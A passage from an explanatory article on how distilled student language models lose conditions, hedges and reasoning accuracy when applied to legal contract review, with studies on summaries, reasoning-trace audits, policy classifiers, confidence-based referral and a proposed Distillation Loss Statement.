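The student model fabricated more often on short articles. On the 22 articles of up to 1,200 characters, 55% of its summaries contained only supported claims, compared with 64% for the untrained model. One summary described a presidency as an "Obama-style conflict", which wasn't in the article. On longer articles the student did better than the untrained model (79% against 72%). The nine-point gap on short articles amounts to about two summaries, and Chaganti treats it only as a possible direction. The effect is still worth testing on legal text, where a single clause is often shorter than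 1,200 characters.

Chaganti's comparison with a second teacher gives the most direct evidence here that students inherit omissions. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size as the first teacher but without reasoning training, wrote summaries that were just as well supported (96%) but vaguer. Its students included a specific takeaway in only 16.5% of their summaries, less than half the untrained model's rate, so they had learned to leave out details they would otherwise have included more often. They scored 77.8% on the check for unsupported claims, slightly above the first teacher's students, because vague summaries contain little that could be false.

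### Teachers that drop the limits of a claim

Large models can drop conditions when they summarise. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. In one original, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at either of two weekly doses. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and it added the claim that the drug was safe.

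DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. A possible explanation from *Generics in science communication* (2026) is that models interpret statements without a quantity, such as "the drug is effective", more broadly than their authors may intend.

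These rates overstate the problem for contracts. A change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as a broader conclusion, so the rates don't measure how many summaries lost a condition.

The models in that study date from 2023 to early 2025, but newer ones make similar errors. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) checked the main conclusions of model-written research reports against the documents they cited. About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the evidence, as were about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. A model did the scoring, and a human annotator agreed with 62% of its flags. Reports that combine many documents also give a model more chances to overstate than a summary of one contract does.

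In the same study, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna the full text of the cited documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12%, but neither change helped much alone. A developer could do both when a teacher model writes summaries for training.

No published study appears to have counted how often large models drop conditions from contract summaries. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives instructions for writing finance texts that would make such a count easier. Each text includes several claims limited to a region, period or group of clients, so a checker knows which limits to look for. A legal version might include a clause that limits a supplier's liability only for claims notified within 12 months, and the checker would see whether the summary keeps the deadline.

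### From the teacher's summary to the student's

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that students trained on their teachers' translations inherited the teachers' strengths and faults. The students hallucinated more than models of the same size trained on the original translations, but they also cleaned up some of the low-quality training data, so a student doesn't copy every fault.

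The Canadian results suggest an inexpensive way to limit inherited omissions. If ten teacher-written summaries produce most of the gain, a lawyer can check them all against the opinions and restore any missing conditions. Small corrections would keep most of the teacher's wording, which may avoid the trouble that student models had with the experts' summaries. Nobody seems to have tried this. A developer could test it by training one student on the corrected summaries and another on the originals, then counting the conditions each omits when summarizing new opinions.

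## Audits of the reasoning that distilled models write

Many student models write a reasoning trace before they answer. A trace can omit a condition just as a summary can, even if the answer is right. Suppose a recipient has given notice and wants to show the file to an accountant who has signed a confidentiality undertaking. A student writes:

1. Section 9.1 allows disclosure to professional advisers.
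2. An accountant is a professional adviser.
3. The disclosure is permitted.

The student model's answer is correct and gets full marks for accuracy, but its reasoning omits whether the accountant's duty of confidence was in writing and whether the recipient had given notice. The same three steps would allow disclosure to an accountant who had only promised secrecy by telephone, or disclosure without notice. Either disclosure would breach the contract.

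Step 1 is also false as written, because 9.1 covers only advisers with written duties. A reviewer reading one step at a time could catch that. If step 1 referred to "some professional advisers", it would be true, and the reviewer would have to notice that two checks were missing.

### A medical student model, checked step by step

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, checked individual reasoning steps before and after distillation. They trained their main student model, Qwen3-8B, on worked solutions to US medical licensing exam questions written by the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2. They then compared the student with the original Qwen3-8B on 1,273 other four-option questions.

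The student's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.4% when the most common of 64 answers was used. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 9.6 to 3.4 points.

The researchers split one trace per question into steps and gave each step separately to a judge model, Kimi-K2.6. The judge also received the question, the options and the right answer, but not the rest of the trace. They instructed it to ignore tone and confidence and to label the step's factual content correct, wrong or uncertain.

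step error rate = wrong steps ÷ (wrong steps + correct steps)

The share of wrong reasoning steps rose from 30.6% before distillation to 50.3% after it, although the teacher's rate was only 17.3%. Part of the rise reflects shorter traces. Per question, wrong steps rose from about 2.4 to 3.2, while correct steps fell from about 5.6 to 3.2.

Keeping only traces with right answers, as developers often do when reusing them for training, would not solve the problem. On the 784 questions where both traces ended in the right answer, the error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

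Jiang and colleagues also looked at how the answers could improve while the reasoning steps got worse. They took each vote over 64 answers, and distillation changed 159 votes from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. In 123 of the 159, the right option had already been the original model's second most common answer. A modest shift in probability among the four options was enough to change the result, so the distilled model didn't need to learn the medical facts behind it.

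The pattern held for other capable students, with smaller increases in larger Qwen models. These figures cover the first 500 questions.

| Student | Accuracy | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 71.6% → 76.6% | 31.0% → 50.1% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
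| Mistral, 7 billion | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |

Mistral's answers were much weaker at the start, and both its answers and its reasoning steps improved. The researchers say the risk is highest when a student model can imitate an expert's style but lacks the knowledge to get each statement right, and when the answer is too short to constrain the explanation. In school science questions, where explanations are brief and closely tied to the answer, the error rate fell only slightly, from 9.2% to 8.6%.

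A yes-or-no legal answer limits what the explanation can say even less than a choice among four diagnoses does. But a contract question usually comes with the clause, so the student model can read the rule instead of recalling it. That could make false reasoning steps less common in contract review than in medicine.

### How far to trust the judges

The result depends on a model's judgement of what is false, so the researchers varied the judge and the way it saw the steps.

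| Check | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6, without the right answer | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6, after each model's steps were rewritten in the other's style | 26.1% | 47.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| Clinical expert, 150 steps | 27.4% | 40.7% |

The two smaller judges, GLM and Hunyuan, provide little additional evidence because they left more than 60% of the steps unlabelled. If all of those steps were correct, the increases would shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points. Kimi left few steps unlabelled, and its increase stays at about 18 points whether those steps count as right or wrong.

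The clinical expert's labels are the best evidence that the increase is real, because the expert didn't know which model had written each step. The expert found a much lower error rate in the teacher's steps, 2.4%. But this was one person reading 150 steps from three models, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues claim only that distillation made false steps more common, not that half of the student's steps are false.

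Showing the judge the right answer seems to have distorted one result. With the answer shown, the error rate for steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. Without it, the rate rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. A judge shown the answer may penalise a model for considering an alternative that turns out to be wrong. The same could happen in law if a student model considers two readings of a clause before choosing one.

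The audit didn't measure whether the reasoning was complete. A judge given only the sentence "An accountant is a professional adviser" will mark it correct and can't detect that the student model left out notice.

### Hedging before and after distillation

Readers might use hedges such as "probably" to decide which steps to check, which would have helped a little in the medical traces. Before distillation, steps with a hedge were wrong 25 percentage points more often than steps without one. After distillation, the gap was 23 points.

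The student model hedged about as much as the original (0.42 versus 0.40) but made far more errors. If those figures are the share of steps with a hedge, the error rate for unhedged steps rose from about 21% in the original to 41% in the student. That is almost as high as the original's error rate for hedged steps, which was about 45%. A reader who had learned to trust the original model's unhedged statements would trust the student's too much.

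Jiang and colleagues traced hedging to a few late layers of the model. In a smaller experiment, they tested whether freezing those layers during training would protect the student. Freezing them did not noticeably reduce Kimi's error rate, which was 43.8% with the layers frozen and 44.3% without.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

Hedging can also disappear during distillation. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The student sees only the problem. The teacher sees the problem and a correct solution. As in on-policy distillation, the teacher corrects text that the student writes:

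loss = Σₜ KL(p(next token | problem, text so far) ‖ p(next token | problem, solution, text so far))

Giving the teacher the solution is efficient because it can then correct every token without being a larger model. But the teacher has no reason to express doubts that the solution has already resolved. If the solution shows that a disclosure is permitted, the teacher doesn't need to write "Wait, does Section 9.2 apply?", though a student working without the solution may need to.

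Researchers gave 100 mathematics problems, with different amounts of help, to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They counted uses of ten words that often express uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

| What the model saw | Score | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and the solution's final write-up | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
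| Problem and a new response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Problem and the full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses explain much of the fall in uncertainty words, but the model also used them less often, at about 14 per 1,000 tokens with no help and 5 with the full solution.

The difference also shows in the probabilities that drive training. The average divergence between student and teacher was 0.076 per token, but it was 0.17 to 0.43 for "maybe", depending on the form of the word, and 0.52 for one form of "Hmm". The training signal is therefore unusually strong where the student starts to express doubt.

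### Unfamiliar problems

Kim and colleagues then trained the same model on 800 correct solutions, written either with or without the full solution in view. The model scored 54.8% on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition math problems, before this training. Its score fell to 51.0% after training on solutions written without the full solution in view, and to 20.2% after training on those written with it. All the training answers were correct, so filtering out wrong answers would not have prevented the drop.

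When the model learned from the self-teacher's corrections to its own attempts, its AIME score fell by about 40%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised the score slightly. Self-distillation may hurt smaller models more, since it lowered Qwen3's score by 46% at 1.7 billion parameters and by 12% at 8 billion.

Self-distillation works better on a narrow range of problems. In earlier chemistry experiments with only six main types of question, it made responses shorter and more accurate. In mathematics, training on up to 128 problems quickly produced high training scores but hurt performance on unfamiliar tests, and smaller training sets hurt it more. By analogy, a student model may not need to write out its doubts to answer a fixed list of questions about powers of attorney, but it might need to when it reviews new kinds of exception.

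To test whether losing the uncertainty words caused the decline, the researchers penalised those words during reinforcement learning. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. This supports their explanation, but the penalty may also have removed the work that follows a word like "wait", such as a second calculation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of expressing doubt from the effect of the extra work.

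One of their examples looks much like missing a condition in a contract. The model had to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the two rows add up to 999 and the three columns add up to 99. The right answer is 45. After self-distillation, the model worked out that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and those in the top row to 8. It then ignored the top-row condition, counted every grid that met the column condition, and answered 1,000. It checked this answer against the example in the question, but that example met both conditions, so it couldn't reveal the mistake.

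### Doubt is different from a legal condition

"Probably" indicates the model's confidence, and "written" describes what the contract requires. A sentence can include either word without the other.

| Sentence in a trace | Expresses doubt | Keeps the writing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant qualifies only if her duty is in writing. | No | Yes |
| The accountant probably qualifies, provided her duty is in writing. | Yes | Yes |
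| The accountant probably qualifies. | Yes | No |
| The accountant qualifies. | No | No |

A student model that writes the first sentence instead of the second drops the hedge but still states the same legal rule, which could be an improvement if the hedge was unnecessary. A student that writes the third instead of the second sounds just as cautious but omits the condition.

Counting hedge words can't distinguish these changes, and in legal text it would also count words that aren't hedges. The list that Jiang and colleagues used to locate hedging inside the model includes "may", "likely" and "generally". But "may" in "the recipient may disclose the file" grants permission, and "likely" in "information likely to harm the discloser" sets a threshold that a court might have to apply.

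The self-distillation study has the opposite limitation. To check their word list, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to count expressions of uncertainty but not mathematical conditions such as "if x = 0". The count fell from 21.4 per response to 9.2 after self-distillation. This is strong evidence that the model expressed less doubt, but it doesn't show whether the model used fewer conditions.

The two losses could still be connected, since a model that no longer writes "wait" may also stop going back to check Section 9.2. A developer could test this by counting hedges and contract conditions separately in the same student's traces, before and after distillation.

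### Whether the trace explains the answer

A serious objection to reading much into traces is that a model may not reach its answer through the steps it writes. If so, a worse trace need not mean a worse decision. Jiang and colleagues cite experiments by Wadhwa and colleagues (2024) in which student models still benefited from a teacher's explanations even when these were shuffled or came after the answer, so coherent reasoning can't have been necessary for those gains.

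In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on long mathematical solutions. The students' use of words such as "wait" and "recheck" followed their teachers'. Removing one part of the weight changes learned in training reduced the use of these words to between 0.2% and 10% of its previous level. The researchers treat such words as only a surface sign of reasoning, so a trace full of them may reflect the teacher's style more than careful checking.

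Jiang and colleagues tested whether their medical student model chose an answer first and justified it afterwards. They interrupted its reasoning traces after each step and measured the probability it assigned to the answer it would eventually give. Before the first step, this probability averaged 64%, compared with 75% for the original model. The student model also settled on its answer slightly later, after 1.7 steps instead of 1.4.

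The researchers conclude that the model does not simply choose an answer and then write a trace to justify it. The result is evidence against the idea that distillation made the student more likely to choose its answer before writing the trace. But the student's traces averaged seven steps, and it usually settled on an answer within the first two, so many of the later steps may have had little influence on the answer.

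For legal qualifiers, the minimal-pair test described earlier is better evidence than the trace of how a student reaches its answer, because it shows whether the word "written" affects that answer. A tester can also edit the trace, for example by inserting "The accountant's duty is only oral", and see whether the answer changes.

A false step in the reasoning can do harm even if it didn't affect the answer, because a lawyer may rely on the explanation or a developer may train another model on it. To find such errors, an auditor must check what each step states, but doesn't need a theory of how the model works. The word-overlap scores that Ramesh and colleagues used can't check what a step states.

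### The closest audits of legal reasoning

No published study appears to have audited a distilled model's legal reasoning step by step. In the closest study, *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) tested five ready-made models on 175 multiple-choice questions about US civil procedure, each given with the relevant rules and exceptions. They used GPT-4o to check the models' reasoning for misread rules, irrelevant steps and invented facts.

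| Model | Right answers | Right answers with no faulty step | Share of right answers with no faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 37.1% | 13.1% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.1% | 13.7% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.7% | 21.7% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.5% | 41.7% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 44.5% | 60% |

The two small models were least likely to support a right answer with sound reasoning. The low figures are partly due to the evaluator, which labelled only 86% to 94% of sound steps as sound. If it wrongly flags one sound step in ten, a flawless four-step trace has a 66% chance of passing (0.9⁴). When people checked traces for 30 of the questions, they found no faulty step in eight of Llama's 13 right answers and 15 of GPT-4 Turbo's 18.

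Such errors are hard to label, as one question shows. Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year course and has no definite plans to leave. Her legal home depends on whether she intends to stay "indefinitely", which here means without a definite plan to leave. GPT-4o, the evaluator, marked a reasoning step as a misreading because the step called her intent "somewhat ambiguous", although Mishra and colleagues also describe her plans as ambiguous. The step expressed doubt about the facts, but GPT-4o treated this as a mistake about the legal test.

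Their categories include a correct conclusion drawn from incomplete premises, which fits the student model that omitted the checks for writing and notice. But they report that automatic evaluators have difficulty determining whether an explanation is complete, and their main scores don't measure completeness.

Li and colleagues tested distilled student models on contracts and statutes, but judged each explanation as a whole. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, rejected an explanation if it found any potential error. The table gives the share of accepted explanations for the teacher, Qwen3-30B, and its students, before and after training.

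| Test | Teacher | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of consumer contracts | 92% | 66% → 77% | 70% → 89% |
| Type of contract clause | 93% | 75% → 85% | 81% → 83% |
| Tax statutes | 51% | 18% → 44% | 37% → 42% |
| Privacy policies | 65% | 24% → 58% | 30% → 59% |

Unlike in the medical audit, the explanations improved along with the answers on every test. One possible reason is that these students started out weak, as Mistral did in the medical study. Another is that Li and colleagues trained them on pairs of faulty and corrected explanations, which target reasoning errors directly. The judge was also a fairly small model and may have missed errors that a stronger one would catch.

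Explanations improved on average, but right answers still weren't safe to trust because many came with explanations that the judge rejected. On the tax statutes, this happened in at least 31% of the larger student's responses (73% right answers minus 42% accepted explanations) and at least 35% of the teacher's (86% minus 51%), so the weakness existed before distillation. On privacy policies, the minimum for the smaller student rose from 6% (30% minus 24%) to 23% (81% minus 58%) as its answers improved.

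Two other works suggest how a legal audit could find missing steps as well as false ones. *LexReward* (2026) instructs a reviewing model to check whether an essential step is missing between the premises and the conclusion. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) uses both a person and large models to score human-rights assessments on whether each of four expected steps is present and how thorough it is.

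For the confidentiality clause, the expected steps are to check that the accountant is a professional adviser, that the duty is in writing and that notice came first. Lawyers could write this list before seeing any traces, and a judge could look for each step in the traces of the teacher, the student and the student's original model. Running the minimal-pair test on the same questions would help to interpret the gaps. If the student answers both versions of the clause correctly but never mentions the writing requirement, its explanation is what needs to improve. A student that mentions the requirement but gives both versions the same answer isn't applying it.

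## Distilled models in use and the oversight of them

Docusign, which sells software for signing and managing agreements, processes more than a million documents a day. Running a large model on each would cost too much, so the company trained a smaller student model to extract over 50 types of information from contracts, such as the effective date. Docusign's *How a Small Model Learned to Do a Large Model's Job* describes the process.

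The company's legal experts first wrote guidelines for each type of information. Even "effective date" needs one, because a lease can have both a signing date and a commencement date, and some contracts give only an "execution date". Engineers turned the guidelines into a separate prompt for each type, added examples that address common errors, and gave the prompts to a large reasoning model, the teacher. The teacher labelled anonymised documents, and the student model trained on the labels. The student's prompt is simpler and covers several types at once, so it has to learn most of the guidelines from the labels.

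Docusign had three people independently annotate each document in the test set, and a panel settled their disagreements. The company reports that the student's F1 is about one percentage point below the teacher's, at roughly a hundredth of the cost and a quarter of the response time. The student is seven points more accurate than the large model it replaced, which had no fine-tuning. Much of that gain may come from the experts' guidelines, since the teacher also used them and scored slightly higher than the student.

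This is the company's own account, and it does not cover exceptions. It also omits absolute scores, the size of the test set and results by type. If the one-point loss is a simple average over 50 types, one type could have lost 50 points while the others stayed the same. A date is easier to check than a cap on liability with several carve-outs.

Docusign warns that any gap in the teacher's instructions passes into the labels and then into the student. If the experts later add an exception to a guideline, the teacher can apply it as soon as its prompt changes, but the student probably needs new labels and another round of training.

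### Relying on the teacher's test results

Suppose a firm's lawyers test a large model on 200 questions about exceptions and approve it for use. Engineers then distil it into a smaller model and show that the smaller model scores within a point of the large one on ordinary questions. Nobody repeats the lawyers' test, because the large model has already passed. The firm can then end up using a smaller model that ignores qualifiers such as "written", even though the lawyers approved only the large one.

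A developer who follows official advice can still miss a distilled model's errors on exceptions. *AI Insights*, the UK government's guidance, recommends collecting 2,000 to 5,000 prompts, reviewing about 10% of the teacher model's answers and setting aside 10% to 20% of the data to validate the student. The review covers only the teacher's answers. Validation compares the student's answers with the teacher's, so the score measures agreement with the teacher rather than accuracy. If 5% of the prompts depend on an exception, the validation set contains only 10 to 50 such prompts.

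The guidance also tells developers to try the student on new examples, find its weak areas and retrain it, usually two or three times. That would expose the problem if the new examples include enough exceptions. The simplest precaution is to test the student on the 200 questions that the teacher passed. The lawyers have already written and answered them, so this takes little extra work.

Each retrained version needs the same test. Docusign's production models are now in their seventh generation, and its engineers compare versions on a shared platform that shows where a new model does worse. A firm could use this kind of comparison to block any version that handles exceptions less accurately, even if its average score rises.

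### Classifiers that apply a written policy

Companies also use small models to check messages against a written policy, for example to stop a chatbot from promising refunds. This resembles contract review because the model has to apply the rules and exceptions in its prompt.

Suppose a policy forbids an airline's chatbot to promise refunds, except for flights the airline has cancelled and only after written confirmation. A classifier that overlooks the exception flags promises that the policy allows, and a reviewer may notice the error. If it overlooks the word "written", it passes promises made after only spoken confirmation. When people review only flagged messages, they don't see this second error unless a customer complains.

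In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for such policies with help from larger models. GPT-4o judged each conversation against one rule at a time, because general models do best with a single rule, and larger models wrote explanations of the violations. The student then had to apply all the rules together. Policies in the test set have 13.8 rules on average and up to 91. The 8-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard scored higher than GPT-4o-mini on this test.

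A high score doesn't show that the classifier uses the rule that decides a case. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by deleting only the rule that a conversation violated, which changed the right verdict to "safe". DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version changed its verdict correctly in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model with half as many parameters, did so in 64%, or 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

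The researchers conclude that training on policies weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. Their comparison can't establish this, because it includes no 8-billion-parameter model without that training. It is also uneven, because Qwen3-4B's 64% probably covers only the violations it caught when it answered without reasoning. Its accuracy and F1 on the same test imply that these were at most 30% of the total. DynaGuard caught about 2.7 times as many, and some of those may have been harder.

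A second test gives clearer evidence of a weakness. Reordering the rules shouldn't affect the verdict, but it lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%. A classifier that depends on rule order may also struggle when an exception is far from the rule it limits, though the researchers didn't test that.

LPG, the researchers' own 4-billion-parameter student, was trained on policy lists that varied between examples. On a version of DynaGuard's test with shuffled and deleted rules, it scored 72.2%, barely above DynaGuard's 71.8%. Its "unsafe" verdicts include the number of the supposedly broken rule, as in "unsafe, policy 3", which helps a reviewer check for a false alarm. A "safe" verdict includes no rule number, so when it is wrong, a reviewer can't tell whether the student misapplied an exception or missed the ban entirely.

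In related work on images, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that recognising unsafe pictures and adjusting to a changed policy were different abilities, and that larger models still had difficulty adjusting. Some subjects, including regulated goods and privacy, also needed more precise handling of exceptions.

### A student trained on contradictory policies

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a developer can achieve by training and testing directly on changed rules. The paper's 9-billion-parameter classifier reads a policy and a post and answers with a single digit. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, produced most of the training labels, and people corrected some of them.

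Each policy lists what it bans, what it exempts and some borderline examples. The researchers wrote stricter and more permissive versions by changing these lists, for instance by removing or adding an exemption. The same post could then violate one version and comply with another, much like a minimal pair.

CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech on policies and posts it hadn't seen in training, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. For harassment, CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 30%. This internal test used the same labelling process as the training data, which probably favoured CoPE. On Ethos, a public hate-speech benchmark, the two models tied at 84%. The results don't include a separate score for posts whose verdict depends on an exemption.

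The labelling process can also miss errors. To find unclear wording, the researchers had another model rewrite each policy without changing its meaning. SafetyKit labelled posts under both versions, and people reviewed only posts whose two labels differed. If SafetyKit overlooked an exemption in both versions, the labels matched and nobody checked them.

The researchers revised each policy until the two sets of labels agreed closely (F1 above 0.9). A company can rewrite its own content policy this way, but a lawyer reviewing a signed contract has to apply "reasonable" or "material" as written. CoPE's results are therefore more encouraging for precise exceptions than for vague ones.

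### Relying on a student's summary or explanation

A lawyer who reads only a summary is unlikely to notice that it omits "written" before "duties of confidence", and may approve disclosure to an accountant who promised secrecy by telephone. Such omissions are a practical concern, because even the best student model trained on Canadian court opinions left out important facts.

A model's explanations can give reviewers false confidence. In the audit of medical reasoning, distillation improved the student's answers but made false steps in its reasoning more common. A reviewer who has seen mostly correct answers may start to trust the explanations as well.

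Corrections from users won't fully solve the problem. Docusign is more likely to add a document to its datasets if users had to correct extracts from it. This helps with visible errors such as a wrong date, but a user who sees a plausible extract without its exception has no reason to correct it, so the feedback will contain too few examples of omissions. Docusign also collects examples of known types of failure, but someone has to discover each type first.

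Random spot checks find rare omissions slowly. Suppose 2% of a distilled model's summaries leave out a condition that matters. A lawyer who compares 50 random summaries with their contracts has a 36% chance of finding no omissions (0.98⁵⁰). A more efficient method would be to search each contract for "except", "unless", "subject to" and "provided that", and show those passages beside the summary. The lawyer could then check whether each condition appears, although the search would miss limits that are in definitions or worded differently.

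Some systems save time by explaining only the difficult cases. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a small classifier that predicts, for each policy, whether the verdict is hard, and writes an explanation only if it is. On policies it had not seen in training, its F1 was 88.2% whether it explained verdicts selectively or explained them all, and 86.6% when it explained none. Across all the tests, explaining selectively cut the average response time from 11.6 to 7.5 seconds.

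The researchers trained the classifier to recognise hard cases by how often three models agreed on a verdict. They also penalised it more for leaving a hard case unexplained than for explaining an easy one. But if all three models overlook the same exception, they agree, and the case counts as easy. The classifier then learns to give a bare verdict where an explanation might have helped a reviewer find the mistake.

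### Sending doubtful cases to the teacher or a lawyer

A firm can let the student model answer when its confidence is above a threshold and send other questions to the teacher model or a lawyer. This works best when the student is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy.

Distillation can pass on a teacher's overconfidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher's average confidence was 74.5%, but its accuracy was 44.7%. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. Another student was trained on the probabilities of a probe, a small classifier trained on the teacher's internal activations. This student's confidence was 35.5%, much closer to its accuracy of 29.4%.

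The firm can fix average overconfidence fairly easily by raising the threshold, but a student that is most confident on the questions it gets wrong is harder to deal with. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives an example from self-distillation. On the 10% of questions with the lowest probe estimates, the original model was right 14% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 68%. That average was 76% after training on the model's own stated confidence and 30% after training on the probe's estimates instead.

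For missed exceptions, the second problem is more serious. Suppose a student answers 1,000 questions and misses 20 exceptions, and the firm can refer only the 100 answers with the lowest confidence. If confidence is unrelated to these errors, the referrals will include about two of the 20. If the student treats every exception as a plain ban and answers "no" with high confidence, the referrals will include none. The firm should measure how many missed exceptions fall below the referral threshold, as well as the student's overall calibration.

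*Distillation Scaling Laws* shows that a student trained on the teacher's top answers was calibrated against those answers, so its confidence estimated the chance of matching the teacher rather than of being right. If that also holds for contract models trained on a teacher's labels, low confidence is a reasonable signal for asking the teacher, but it does not reveal mistakes the student has learned from the teacher.

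In the invented minimal-pair test described earlier, the student failed 50 of 200 pairs. The teacher passed 32 of those, so referring them to the teacher would correct the errors, but the other 18 would still need a lawyer. The teacher also failed 12 pairs that the student passed, and referring those to the teacher would replace right answers with wrong ones.

Cost affects where to set the threshold for referring questions to the teacher. If a student costs a hundredth as much to run as its teacher, as Docusign reports, referring 10% of questions makes the whole system 11 times as expensive as the student alone, but still only about a ninth as expensive as using the teacher for everything. Lawyers cost far more, so a firm may want to reserve them for questions on which the two models differ or the contract is unclear.

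The confidence threshold for referral may also need to change when the system changes. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes a pair of models in which the weaker one receives solution strategies for its questions. On two sets of mathematical problems, strategies retrieved for each question made the weaker model more accurate. They also moved more of its answers into the 90% to 100% confidence range, so a fixed threshold would refer fewer of them. Fewer referrals are an improvement if the extra confidence is justified, which the firm would have to check separately for legal exceptions.

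Less is known about students that carry out several steps on their own, such as finding a contract, reading it and drafting a notice. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes whether calibration transfers to smaller agents as largely untested. Small errors can accumulate over many steps and lead the student into situations the teacher would have avoided. A confidence measure fitted to the teacher would then overestimate the student's reliability.

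Firms can also refer text to the teacher based on its wording, such as every clause containing "except" or "notwithstanding", however confident the student is. This doesn't depend on the student's calibration, but it could send a large share of contracts to the teacher, and it would miss a cross-referenced notice requirement that uses none of the listed words.

### A Distillation Loss Statement for contract review

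Wang proposes that developers report such weaknesses in a Distillation Loss Statement with eight items. The following example is for an invented student model that advises on confidentiality agreements. It reuses the results of the minimal-pair test, and its other figures are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Staff ask whether an agreement allows a disclosure. A lawyer checks every "yes", and staff act on "no" without review. |
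| Primary metric | Accuracy on 1,000 ordinary questions: teacher 97%, student 96%. |
| Critical off-metric capabilities | Applying exceptions, qualifiers and cross-references, and declining to answer when part of the agreement is missing. |
| Preservation targets | The teacher's probabilities in training, and its correct answers to both halves of each minimal pair. |
| Stress distributions | 200 minimal pairs checked by two lawyers, and 50 agreements with a cross-referenced section removed. |
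| Observed or unmeasured losses | The student fails 32 of the 170 pairs the teacher passes. It answers 20 of the 50 incomplete agreements instead of declining, compared with five for the teacher. Not measured: agreements over 40 pages, and explanations. |
| Accepted losses or intended divergences | The student passes 12 pairs the teacher fails, and these count as corrections. A wrong "yes" is acceptable because a lawyer checks it. A wrong "no" is not. |
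| Deployment implication | A lawyer must also check "no" if the agreement contains an exception. The student must not handle incomplete agreements. |

Filling in the table shows a flaw in the original plan. Nobody was going to review "no" answers, but a student model that overlooks an exception usually answers "no".

Wang sets no limit on acceptable losses, because the same loss can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. The statement therefore depends on the developer's honesty and judgement. A developer who ran no test on exceptions could write "not measured" and still complete the form, but a buyer would then know which test to ask for.

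Statements can take more or less work depending on the risk. Wang accepts that a few lines may be enough for a narrow, low-risk student model. When the teacher model is closed, Wang recommends comparing whatever developers can observe, such as repeated answers to the same question and refusals.

### Comparing with the teacher or testing the student alone

Someone who only wants correct answers could object that the teacher is irrelevant. A client with a question about an accountant doesn't care what a larger model would have said. The teacher may also be wrong, and Stanton and colleagues found a case where closer imitation made a student less accurate. CoPE is a good practical argument for the objection, since Chakrabarti and colleagues could judge it by its labels on unseen policies without showing that it copied any particular model. On this view, a developer should spend the budget on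 more test questions for the student.

Wang's position is strongest when the student replaces a teacher that people already trust. They may rely on things the teacher does that no one has written down, such as mentioning that a schedule is missing. A test of the student covers only the abilities that someone thought to include. Comparing the two models can reveal others, and a public statement warns users about those that nobody measured.

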